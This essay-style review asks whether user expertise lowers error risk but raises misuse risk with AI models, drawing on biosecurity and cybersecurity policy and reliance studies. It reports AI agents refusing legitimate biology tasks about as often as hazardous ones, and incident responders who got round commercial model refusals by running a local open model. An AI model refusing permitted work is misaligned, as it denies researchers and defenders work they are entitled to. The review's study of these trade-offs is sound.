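# Does user expertise lower error risk but raise misuse risk in AI deployment?

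## Two risks that depend on who the user is

People with very different training ask AI models the same questions. A pharmacist and a patient might both ask about a drug, for example, and the model often has little information to tell them apart. Knowing the field may help a user notice a wrong answer, but it may also make it easier to do harm with a correct one. Companies that run AI models therefore have to decide whether to restrict skilled users less than beginners, more, or equally.

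OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that is hard to judge. A vulnerability is a flaw that an intruder could use to get into a system. Suppose two people type this request: a security engineer who has reviewed software for ten years, and the owner of a small online shop who pieced its website together from tutorials.

If the model misses a serious flaw and reports that the code is sound, the shop owner has no way of telling and puts the site online, leaving customers' details open to theft. The engineer may run her own tests and find the flaw, or she may be in a hurry and accept the answer. If the model finds the flaw, either user can repair it. But a user who writes "my" code may not own it, and in that case the correct answer shows a thief where to look. A thief with the shop owner's skills might not know what to do next,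 but one with the engineer's skills probably would.

Such questions are called dual-use because their answers serve both beneficial and harmful ends. They are common in computer security because, as OpenAI notes elsewhere, defensive and offensive work often draw on the same knowledge. Biology has the same problem, since legitimate research and weapons work often need the same materials and equipment.

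### Error, misuse and uplift

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that a group of governments initiated, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. By that definition, error risk is the expected harm from well-meaning users who act on wrong AI output, and misuse risk is the expected harm from users who mean to do harm and get help from AI output.

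*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, draws a similar line between misuse and what it calls mistakes. The paper sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because adversaries and accidents require different remedies. Its example of a mistake involves no user: an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. Error risk is narrower, covering only cases where a person could have stopped the AI's output from causing harm, which is why that person's skill matters.

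*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes misuse as harm that can occur even when the system follows its user's instructions. The harmful aim comes from the user, and the model changes what that user can accomplish. A more accurate model therefore lowers error risk but, other things being equal, raises misuse risk.

Two other combinations are possible. A wrong answer may spoil an attack, unless the attacker is skilled enough to notice the error. A correct answer can lead to an accident if the user is careless. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, uses the term "gray zone" for hobbyists, under-resourced laboratories and newcomers who handle dangerous biological material at the edge of the usual rules, and whose intent is benign or unclear. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also lists harm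 by well-intentioned but incautious people alongside deliberate misuse. Such accidents fall under neither misuse risk nor error risk as defined above, because the user meant no harm and a more accurate model would not have helped when the answer was already correct.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the other tools they could have used, usually the internet. The comparison matters. If a search engine would have led the thief to the same flaw in the same time, the model has added nothing, however alarming its answer looks on the page. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts the general idea in a schematic formula:

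$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

A person's capability with assistance depends on their unaided capability, the model's capability, and X, their access to outside resources such as tools or information. Uplift is the gap between that assisted capability and what the same person could do with ordinary tools. The formula does not specify the shape of f, and the argument about skilled users depends on it. The gap should be widest for people with little skill if the model's help substitutes for skill, but it should widen as skill grows if the help amplifies skill.

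Researchers use "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards for experiments that give some people AI and others none, reports that one organisation's papers use the word for any gain in human performance, another's for help to bad actors, and a third's for improvement from one model version to the next. It also objects that the word implies AI helps, when access to AI can make people worse at a task. That objection is fair, so uplift here can be zero or negative.

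Who gains "more" from a model also depends on whether the gain is measured in relative or absolute terms. Suppose a model's help raises a beginner's chance of completing a harmful task from 1% to 4%, and an expert's from 40% to 50%. The beginner's chance quadruples while the expert's rises by only a quarter, but the expert gains ten percentage points and the beginner only three. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) makes this point about state actors, whose relative gain may be small because they start so high, although a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. Estimating the increase in expected harm requires the absolute gain, which can't be calculated from a ratio alone.

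### Four meanings of "expert"

The security engineer in the example is an expert in several ways at once, and arguments about safeguards often slide between them.

From here on, "expertise" means a user's trained skill in the field their question is about. Skill at using AI is separate. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), an experiment on workplace training, calls it AI Interaction Competence and divides it into writing precise prompts, checking the output for accuracy and bias, and refining the result over several exchanges. A retired virologist who has never used a chatbot has expertise in virology but lacks this competence, while a student who uses one all day may have the competence without the expertise.

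She may also hold a credential, such as a degree, a certificate or a job at a known firm. A credential is evidence of skill, though sometimes old evidence, and many able programmers have none. Good intent is a separate attribute, which skill, fluency with AI and a credential do not guarantee. An insider, someone who abuses legitimate access, can have all three. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct danger because they can get past the identity and authorisation checks that would stop an outsider.

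Of these, only skill in the field directly affects both risks. It helps users check doubtful answers and gives attackers what they need to act on sound ones. Intent determines which risk applies but doesn't change how well anyone does the work. A credential is a sign that a company can check when it cannot observe skill or intent, but it has no effect by itself. Skill at using AI is the hardest to set aside because it helps people get more out of a model, for good or ill, but much of it depends on skill in the field. A habit of verifying answers is of little use to someone who can't recognise a mistake, though a beginner can at least look up a source.

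*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* identifies field expertise and AI literacy as the two traits most likely to change what AI does for a person, and recommends measuring both before assigning participants to groups. If the participants with field expertise are also the experienced chatbot users, researchers may mistake the effect of one trait for the effect of the other.

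"Novice" needs the same care, because each study sets its own cut-off. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define non-experts differently in different fields. In chemistry, non-experts must have completed at least one college-level course in the subject or a related one, and may have at most an unfinished major or minor, or equivalent experience. In the nuclear field, they may have taken at most two courses, and there is no minimum. A person who had never studied science would therefore qualify for the nuclear group but not the chemistry one.

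### Safeguards against error and safeguards against misuse

A safeguard is any measure that limits what a model gives a user or monitors how people use it. For this question, the important difference between safeguards is what they are meant to prevent.

A developer can guard against error by attaching a warning to the answer or having the model cite sources that the user can look up. The model can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer when it is too unsure. The organisation using the model can require a qualified person to approve the output before anyone acts on it. Shah and colleagues add measures that do not involve the user: making the model more capable, keeping it out of settings with extreme stakes, checking its actions automatically, and releasing it in stages. All of these measures are designed for a user who wants the right answer and would welcome the help.

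Safeguards against misuse assume that the user may intend harm. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run filters that estimate how likely an exchange is to be harmful, and monitor accounts for patterns of such exchanges. They can also divide users into access tiers and reserve the most dangerous capabilities for those they have vetted. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5. A version with trusted access covered most defensive security work, and a more specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was meant for authorised testers who needed to confirm that a flaw could be exploited.

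"Loosening safeguards for experts" can therefore mean either removing warnings or lifting refusals. Dropping a paragraph of warnings from an answer to a pharmacist saves her time and gives her nothing she couldn't already get from the model, though she may check the answer a little less carefully. Lifting a refusal gives her information or assistance the model would otherwise have withheld, which could harm other people if she is lying about her purpose. Users may not be able to tell which kind of safeguard they have met, because a model may reply "I can't answer that" either when it is unsure or when the answer is dangerous. A skilled user can reasonably ask an unsure model for a best guess, marked as a guess, but a dangerous answer may be dangerous because she has the skill to use it.

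A company could relax its safeguards against error for skilled users while keeping or tightening its safeguards against misuse. Much of the disagreement over whether safeguards should be loosened, tightened or left unchanged arises because people have different safeguards in mind.

Measures against one risk can also affect the other. A refusal prevents a wrong answer as well as misuse, but it also withholds the right answer, and a citation helps an attacker check the facts just as it helps a nurse. Some measures are meant to reduce both risks. GovAI proposes that users should have to show a biosafety certificate, or some similar assurance, before they get managed access to models with high-risk biological capabilities. This rule would mainly prevent accidents, but it would also make unauthorised work easier to spot.

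### Two claims to test

The idea that expertise lowers one risk and raises the other is really two claims, and either could be true without the other.

One claim is that experts catch more errors. A fair test would show trained and untrained people the same AI answers, some right and some wrong, and count how many wrong answers each group accepts and how many right answers each group rejects. Both counts matter because a person who distrusts everything catches every error but gets no use from the model. The claim would be in doubt if trained people accepted wrong answers as often as beginners did, or if they caught more of them only by rejecting more right ones. It would also weaken if the advantage disappeared under ordinary working conditions, with little time and a tool that is usually right, or if it faded as people came to rely on the tool. Experts also tend to ask harder questions,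 where mistakes may be harder to see, so an advantage on identical questions might not hold when each group asks its own.

The other claim is that experts gain more harmful capability from AI than beginners do. Testing it requires measuring uplift at several skill levels, on the same task and compared with the same ordinary tools. Experts are more dangerous than beginners even without AI, so the claim holds only if the uplift itself increases with skill.

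Gupta and colleagues give a reason to expect something like the latter. They excluded some people from their study on the grounds that those with no training cannot act on a model's guidance, and those with medium or high skill already know enough to plan or carry out an attack without it. If they are right, uplift is greatest for people with a little training and smaller for those with less or more. Chan and colleagues give a different reason why novices might gain less, and they allow for more uplift among experts. They suggest that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists in a neighbouring field might use a model to fill a gap in their knowledge, while specialists in the field itself would mostly gain speed, breadth and help when something goes wrong. It is hard to say in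 advance whether that last kind of gain is small, because help with a single step could be most of what a competent group lacked.

Some results can look like evidence against the second claim when they are not. If experts already score close to full marks on a test, a model can't raise their scores much, so the test can't show how much the model helps them. A test can also be too hard to register a gain, because beginners fail it with or without help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that showing an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as showing the effect at all, so a small study that finds no difference between experts and novices is weak evidence that there is none. Results also depend on which part of the work a study measures. Planning on paper and carrying out a procedure at the bench call for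 different skills, so a gain in one may not carry over to the other. Bench work relies heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

Both claims also rely on trained people being better at telling good output from bad. An attacker needs this ability just as an honest user does, and Chan and colleagues give it as one reason they expect trained people to gain more. Evidence that training does little to help people spot a model's mistakes would therefore weaken both claims.

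## Four views on safeguards for skilled users

People who agree that trained users catch more of a model's errors and also gain more power to do harm can still disagree about what an AI company should do. The company might trust these users more, watch them more closely, ask who they are instead of what they know, or give everyone the same answers. Each position has defenders, most of whom write about biology or computer security, but few hold their position in a pure form.

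### Loosening safeguards for people who can check the answer

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its network. Its security team wanted to use a language model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported that this part of the story drew even more attention than the attack.

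One view is that companies should loosen safeguards for skilled users and refuse their requests less often. Its supporters argue that trained people can check what a model tells them, so a wrong answer is less likely to lead them into harm. They also need many of the answers that models refuse to give, because people who defend networks or develop vaccines work with the same material as people who want to cause damage. Skilled users already know much of that material, so a refusal keeps little from them. On this view, refusing them therefore blocks useful work and prevents little harm.

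The complaint about lost work has the best support. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a post from a biology software company, the bioengineer Patrick Boyle describes his daily experience with leading models as "one of frustration". Boyle helped build the test that the post reports. Wintermute and fifteen co-authors (2026) describe how the test gave AI agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 invented ones that concealed a hazard. Many of the agents refused the legitimate tasks about as often as the hazardous ones, or more often. Excess refusals of legitimate tasks increased from biosafety level 1 to level 3. These levels grade the precautions a laboratory must take, and higher levels demand more training, so the mistakes probably fall hardest on highly trained people. Interviews for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026)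 also suggest that safeguards often hinder well-meant research.

Skilled users know less the further they work from their own subject. Gupta and colleagues assumed that people with medium or high skill could plan an attack unaided. That may be true of a specialist working in her own field, but it is less plausible for a bacteriologist who has just started working with viruses. Anyone who asks a model for help also presumably lacks something, even if only time.

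The premise that skilled users can check answers supports dropping warnings, but not lifting refusals meant to prevent misuse, because an attacker who can check answers is more dangerous.

Few of these critics ask companies to treat skill as a reason to lift a refusal. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. LatchBio wants better ways to measure whether a model has judged a task's real risk. Both want safeguards that recognise legitimate work, and skill is at best a hint that work is legitimate. In a February essay for METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, one of the people who ran a large biology trial argues that companies should deploy safeguards early, partly because testing and customer feedback can reduce mistaken refusals.

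### Setting the danger level by what experts could do

AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of danger. In biology, many set that level at the point where a model could meaningfully help a novice produce a known biological threat. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, considers this a mistake. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said the companies reason that people with doctorates are already too skilled to gain much, so a model will help novices first. He countered that software engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than people who have never programmed. He also suspects that the companies focused on novices partly for convenience, because undergraduates are plentiful and cheap to recruit for a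 study.

The argument for his position starts from the advantage Chan and colleagues describe, that trained people ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. They can also carry out a plan, because they have practical skill and often a laboratory. A dangerous improvement in a model therefore becomes useful to them before beginners, so companies should judge a model's danger by what trained people can do with it.

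In 2024 Moulange and his colleagues sorted possible attackers into five types: novices with little training or money, highly capable individuals, and groups at three levels of capability. They expected uplift to be greatest in the middle of the range, rather than simply rising with skill. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested picturing this as an S-shaped curve of the chance of success plotted against expertise. On this curve, people at the low end fail however much coaching they get, while people at the high end succeed without it.

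A small calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a person's chance of success is

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where s is skill relative to the difficulty of the task, and suppose a model's help is worth one extra unit of skill to everyone. A beginner at s = −4 goes from about 2% to 5%. Someone in the middle, at s = 0, goes from 50% to 73%, and a master at s = 4 from 98% to 99%. The beginner has the largest relative gain, but the person in the middle gains about eight times as many percentage points. If skilled users also get more out of the same model, the largest gain moves further up the scale. If the model mainly makes up for missing skill, it moves down.

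Who gains most from a model's help depends on the task, because s does. Wiblin and Moulange agreed that for a feat nobody has yet managed, only a state programme or a top academic laboratory would be close enough for a model's help to matter. For the simplest kinds of attack, novices might gain most, since everyone else could already succeed. A single threshold for "experts" would therefore be nearly as crude as a single threshold for novices.

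The trial discussed in the METR essay strengthened a further argument, which concerns timing. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices, people with at most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience, either AI models or only the internet for eight weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the models did not significantly raise the share who completed the core tasks. Some readers found this reassuring, but others replied that AI helps experts before it helps novices. Skilled people can use a new capability as soon as a model has it, whereas beginners must wait until the model can make up for nearly everything they lack. By the time a study finds that novices succeed, trained people may have been getting dangerous help for years, and a company that waited for that result would tighten its safeguards too late.

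Expert studies would give more warning the longer that delay is, but nobody has measured it. If models improve quickly, experts and novices might cross their thresholds within months of each other. The argument also assumes that the same capability helps both groups. A model that became much better at step-by-step instruction might help beginners a great deal and experts hardly at all, so a study of experts would miss the change.

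METR's essay supports the call for such studies, though its author still finds the novice trial very informative. The trial tested one route to harm, in which a novice attempts laboratory work they could not otherwise do, and the essay urges researchers to start piloting studies of expert uplift now. These are harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, the work needs closer oversight, and experts differ from one another far more than beginners do. A crossover design could address these differences by having each expert do one task with a model and a matched task without it, then comparing their two performances.

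Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more concerned about sophisticated actors than about novices. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes how a model could help someone already skilled in laboratory work by troubleshooting and filling narrow gaps in their knowledge.

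Even so, hardly anyone proposes that companies refuse experts more often than other people. Moulange asks companies to measure expert uplift, and the METR essay calls for trials. A threshold based on expert uplift would tighten safeguards for everyone, because a company normally applies its safeguards to a model rather than to a type of user. The model could then refuse a student's question because of what a trained virologist might do with the answer. A rule that singled out experts would also be easy to evade, since it would give them a reason to hide their training, which is much easier than faking it.

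In a TIME essay, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) make the related complaint that companies and their advisers concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leave states and terrorist groups under-examined. They also argue that a test about pandemic viruses is a poor guide to chemical weapons, explosives and agents that don't spread from person to person, because these involve different technical steps. The distinction between lone attackers and groups is separate from the one between novices and experts, since a lone attacker may be highly trained and a group can pool the partial skills of several people. Studying individual scientists instead of individual undergraduates would therefore still leave states and terrorist groups under-examined. Hersman and Nelson want governments, which hold classified intelligence about attackers, to work with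 companies, which can see suspicious use of their models.

### Checking who is asking and why

A vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, uses this question to argue that a safeguard that looks only at the words of a request will sometimes get it wrong, however good it is. The argument has three premises:

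1. Whether a dual-use answer does harm depends on who receives it and for what purpose.
2. Current safeguards infer both from what the user types, and a dishonest user can make that up.
3. Identity checks, institutional affiliations and official certificates are harder to fake.

Wybitul concludes that models should give sensitive answers only to users who have passed a suitable check. A developer would sort sensitive knowledge into categories with the help of specialists and attach a check to each. Most content would stay open to all. Moderate-risk categories would require an identity check, which costs under two dollars per user and would work mainly by deterring misuse and leaving a trail for investigators. The riskiest categories would require something like a certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. Wybitul presents this as a high-level proposal, and nobody had tested the methods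 for sorting answers into such categories.

The proposal's main strength is that it reduces over-refusal. A company could ask for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, so honest users would lose nothing and might get an answer. Wybitul argues that this need not reduce safety if the checks are strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. But deterring most adversaries may not be enough if the few who remain are highly skilled.

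If the same checks were used to catch harmful requests that models now answer, honest users would have to verify themselves for things they currently get without verification. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But the effect would be uneven, since a microbiologist might run into the rule every day while a literature student would never notice it.

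OpenAI reasons similarly about computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a framework based on identity and trust, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that risk depends on the user, the trust signals around them and their level of access, as well as on the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) called this a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI also wants to see how people use their access. It may limit its more permissive model for customers whose data it does not retain, or who reach the model through another firm's platform, because it knows less about the user and their purpose in those cases.

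Some advocates have a broader aim than sorting honest users from dishonest ones. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes "differential access", which means shaping access to AI to give defenders an advantage over attackers. It sets out three levels, called Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. A summary by IAPS, the think tank that published the proposal, recommends open access and active promotion for lower-risk capabilities, and controlled distribution for medium-risk ones. Defenders have priority even at the strictest level, so that they can prepare before attackers get similar tools. Under this approach, the user's role matters. A hospital's IT manager may deserve early access, even if her skills are modest, because the hospital needs protecting.

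That example also shows that access alone is not enough, since someone without the training to use a powerful security tool gains little from permission to use it. An article in Lawfare by people behind the differential-access proposal compares Anthropic, which gave its restricted cyber model to a small group, with OpenAI, which favours wider distribution with graduated safeguards. It finds that neither company has a concrete plan for helping the organisations that need it most turn access into better defence.

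"Structured access" is an older and more general term for letting people use a model through a channel its developer controls, without giving them a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would require it for auditors and for red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. As models become more capable, accountability under the proposal would mean that an identifiable person answers for the use, the developer keeps a record of it, and someone can step in if it goes wrong. In biology, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security makes a related point about sensitive data for training AI models. She told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to it, but that people should not be posting it anonymously.

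These schemes ignore skill in principle, but in practice they often select for it. A certificate for handling dangerous pathogens is evidence of training, and so is a job on a security team. A company that requires such evidence will give its strongest tools mostly to people who know how to use them. If skilled users gain most from a model, those tools will also do the most damage when the vetting fails.

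Wybitul acknowledges two other drawbacks. Linking real names to requests risks surveillance and leaks, and certificates that exist only in some countries would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes the second problem from a researcher's point of view. It says trusted access could favour selected institutions while ordinary academics get blanket refusals, and it mentions scientists in Brazil. One post cannot show how common the problem is. As a remedy, Wybitul proposes that companies work with regional authorities and review such cases by hand.

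### Drawing the same line for everyone

When a user types "I am a virologist," the model cannot check the claim. Wybitul therefore argues for verifying users outside the chat. This can equally justify setting the same limits for all users instead of sorting them.

The case for a uniform limit also depends on the claim that a model can supply skill, which would make a user's own training a weaker guide to what that user could do. In an essay that Transformer quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* gives a small example, in which a person with no biology expertise used an AI coding agent to modify a specialised biological model. METR's essay notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts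 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Because a chat cannot establish a user's skill, and the model may provide what the user lacks, a company should withhold the most dangerous help from everyone.

GovAI's example supports the claim for work on a computer. The Active Site trial is a reason for caution about applying it to laboratory work, because models from mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent technicians. Those models are now well over a year old, so the result doesn't establish what current ones would do.

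David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, proposed an especially strict safeguard to Transformer: developers could leave the microbiology of infectious disease out of a model's training data altogether. The model would be less useful for some research but very hard to misuse, and he suspects the trade-off is worthwhile. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the pandemic-risk non-profit SecureBio, describes a lighter approach that secures a narrow slice of hazardous information and permits the rest, since the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate. Neither proposal depends on who the user is, though SecureBio's does not rule out special access for some users.

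A uniform limit requires no passport scans or records of who asked about which pathogen, and it treats a scientist in Brazil the same as one in Boston. It is also consistent with Amodei's other concern, that AI might enable experts to cause destruction on a larger scale. But it burdens some users more than others. Manheim's gap in the training data would remove much of what infectious disease researchers wanted from the model, while people outside microbiology would hardly notice it. Hugging Face's investigators ran into trouble because the safeguards treated them like everyone else.

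A company's safeguards also apply only to its own models. Axios reports that some developers of biological models chose not to train on virology data, but that others can take the finished models and add data still available on the web. A company's refusals prevent less misuse the more freely others offer what it withholds, and the people best able to find or build a substitute are often skilled.

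Adopting uniform limits does not settle how strict they should be. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), an account of a roundtable with more than 50 experts, describes two separate dangers. General-purpose models may widen the range of people who can attempt something harmful, while specialised biological tools may extend what sophisticated actors can do. The report concludes that this combination complicates a one-size-fits-all approach. A limit strict enough to stop a capable specialist would also block many uses that are harmless for a beginner. One of the report's policy options, which the participants did not necessarily endorse, is managed access that varies with the level of risk.

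### The points in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy or research is worth giving up to reduce risk. The rest is about five questions of fact.

- Do experts catch more of a model's errors? The case for loosening assumes that they do, and so does the case for thresholds based on experts. A specialist's confidence in her own judgement is not evidence either way.
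- Does that ability last? A licence or degree records what someone could once do. If regular use of AI wears the skill away, a rule that relies on the credential will go on trusting people after the reason for trusting them has gone.
- Who gains the most harmful capability? Moulange expects it to be people in the middle of the range, while the companies' thresholds rest on the idea that novices gain first. The answer may differ between biology and computer security.
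- Who attacks? Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a bioweapon. Novices also far outnumber experts, so a small gain for each of them could add up to more harm than a large gain for a few specialists.
- Can vetting separate honest users from dangerous ones? An identity check establishes a name, and a certificate establishes training, but neither reveals what a person intends. Vetting could still work by deterring people who fear being traced. It would do least against an insider with a clean record, and it could turn away honest researchers who lack the right paperwork.

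## Whether experts catch more of a model's errors

Researchers test whether experts catch more of a model's errors with either real errors the model has made or false advice the researchers plant. They call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

Someone who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. To account for this, many researchers ask for an answer before they show the advice, or include a round without advice. Others check whether the wrong answer matches the advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used a simulation in which doctors in specialist training assessed breast images. It tested for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against the evidence or one's better judgement, and counted an answer as biased only if it matched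 the AI's mistake.

### Why a better checker can score lower

A person can catch more errors than someone else and still make more mistakes overall. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share *a* of them. If a person accepts its wrong answers at rate *o* and rejects its right ones at rate *u*, the share of questions she gets right is

$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o)$$

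When the model is right 80% of the time, a one-point increase in under-reliance (rejecting its correct answers) lowers the user's accuracy four times as much as a one-point increase in over-reliance (accepting its wrong ones).

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online research panel. Participants read short replies in which a tutor praised a student for solving a maths problem, and judged whether the praise was effective. Each person did one round of 20 judgements alone and four rounds with suggestions from the model GPT-4. The researchers arranged the rounds so that 16 of every 20 suggestions were right. Averaged over the four rounds with advice, the results come to this for every 100 judgements:

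| | Trained tutors | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | 66 | 71 |
| Wrong suggestions caught (of 20) | 6 | 4 |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 72 | 75 |

The tutors caught 50% more errors than the other participants, but they also rejected five or six more good suggestions, so they did worse overall. If both groups kept these habits with a weaker model, the tutors would do better only if the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

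Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but error risk depends on the harm each does, which often differs. By these figures, the tutors would be the safer group if accepting a wrong suggestion did more than about three times as much damage as rejecting a right one. That is unlikely when the subject is praise for homework, but easy to imagine with a drug dose.

Whether the tutors' training made them resist is less clear. Without AI they scored 70% and the other participants 71%, so they had no measurable advantage on this task, perhaps because everyone had just taken a short lesson on effective praise. Working alone, both groups missed slightly more than half of the questions that the AI got wrong. Wrong advice raised the tutors' failure rate on these questions by about 18 percentage points and the other group's by 26, so the tutors were harder to mislead even though they did no better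 on their own.

### Confidence without skill, and skill without confidence

The tutors may have trusted themselves more. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of self-belief directly in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They asked 455 people to rate their own financial skill, treated the 115 with the highest ratings as experts, and gave everyone eight personal finance decisions to make with an AI adviser. The advice was always sound, so the experiment could reveal under-reliance but not over-reliance.

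On the last two decisions, the self-rated experts switched to the AI's recommendation 38% of the time, compared with 73% for everyone else. Some of the experts' refusals did no harm, because each question had two good answers and the AI sometimes recommended one when the participant had already picked the other. Refusals did do harm when an expert's first choice was poor and the AI's was better, and the experts' acceptance rate in these cases appeared to fall from 57% to 41% during the session.

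A second group used an AI that withheld its advice on two decisions. The researchers told this group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but they picked the two decisions at random. Self-rated experts in this group accepted 53% of the final recommendations, compared with 38% in the first group, and reported less mental effort. Other participants accepted 68%, compared with 73% in the first group. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, and the accuracy of their first answers made no detectable difference. None of the advice was wrong, so the more receptive experts might also have accepted more bad advice if they had been given any.

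Self-ratings are thus a poor way to decide who can do without warnings. A company that asked users whether they were experts would partly be selecting people who are reluctant to take advice. Such people accept fewer of a model's errors, but also fewer of its correct answers.

People whose skill has been tested in competition behave differently. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) followed 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. Each team agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' suggestions with their stated confidence and reasons, and then chose a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, accuracy rose from 43% before the suggestions to 82% after. Picking one of the AIs at random would have given 59%. The players failed to take a correct suggestion in only 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and abandoned a right answer for a wrong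 one in 1.7%.

Much of this success came from the team recognizing when it didn't know the answer. In about half the cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in its own, and it then almost always took an answer from one of the AIs. But when one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer, the team stayed wrong in 20 of 31 cases.

Gor and colleagues also report that strong players were better calibrated than weak ones, meaning that their confidence better matched whether they were right. The calibration gap was 8% for strong players and 22% for weak ones, though these figures appear in a single line of an appendix. The teams best at the quiz were not the best at using the AI. They tended to reject good suggestions, while the weakest teams tended to accept bad ones and teams in the middle struck the best balance. The contest had nine teams and no beginners, so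 it can't show how much skill helps.

### How many errors experts miss

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an AI's ratings and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. Twelve raters with degrees and teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, but the researchers had changed some of the scores by at least two points. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but did not mention planted errors.

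The raters caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They were also somewhat better at noticing undeserved praise than undeserved criticism.

Raters revised only 17% of their ratings after seeing a sound AI score and 21% after seeing a planted one, so most planted errors did no damage, even when nobody had objected to them. But the raters had chosen their own scores before seeing the AI's. A person who asks a chatbot a question and reads the answer has no earlier judgement to fall back on, so the same errors might do more harm in ordinary use. Dong and colleagues had no novice group, so their figures show only that experts miss many errors.

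Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, compared skill levels on a task much closer to ordinary work. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using an AI coding agent. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that record. Without intervention, the agent would build the substitute from the same information it then used to make the predictions, so the finished model's apparent accuracy of more than 90% was almost meaningless.

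Of the fifteen participants who built a model, four of the six experts (67%) and seven of the nine novices (78%) missed the flaw. The difference is so small that one more expert missing it would have reversed the order. Experts understood their own work better on average, scoring 51% against novices' 22% when the researchers questioned them afterwards, but three of the eight experts scored zero. The only two participants who noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it were data scientists, so skill in the field seems to have been necessary for catching this error but far from sufficient.

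### Doctors who receive wrong advice

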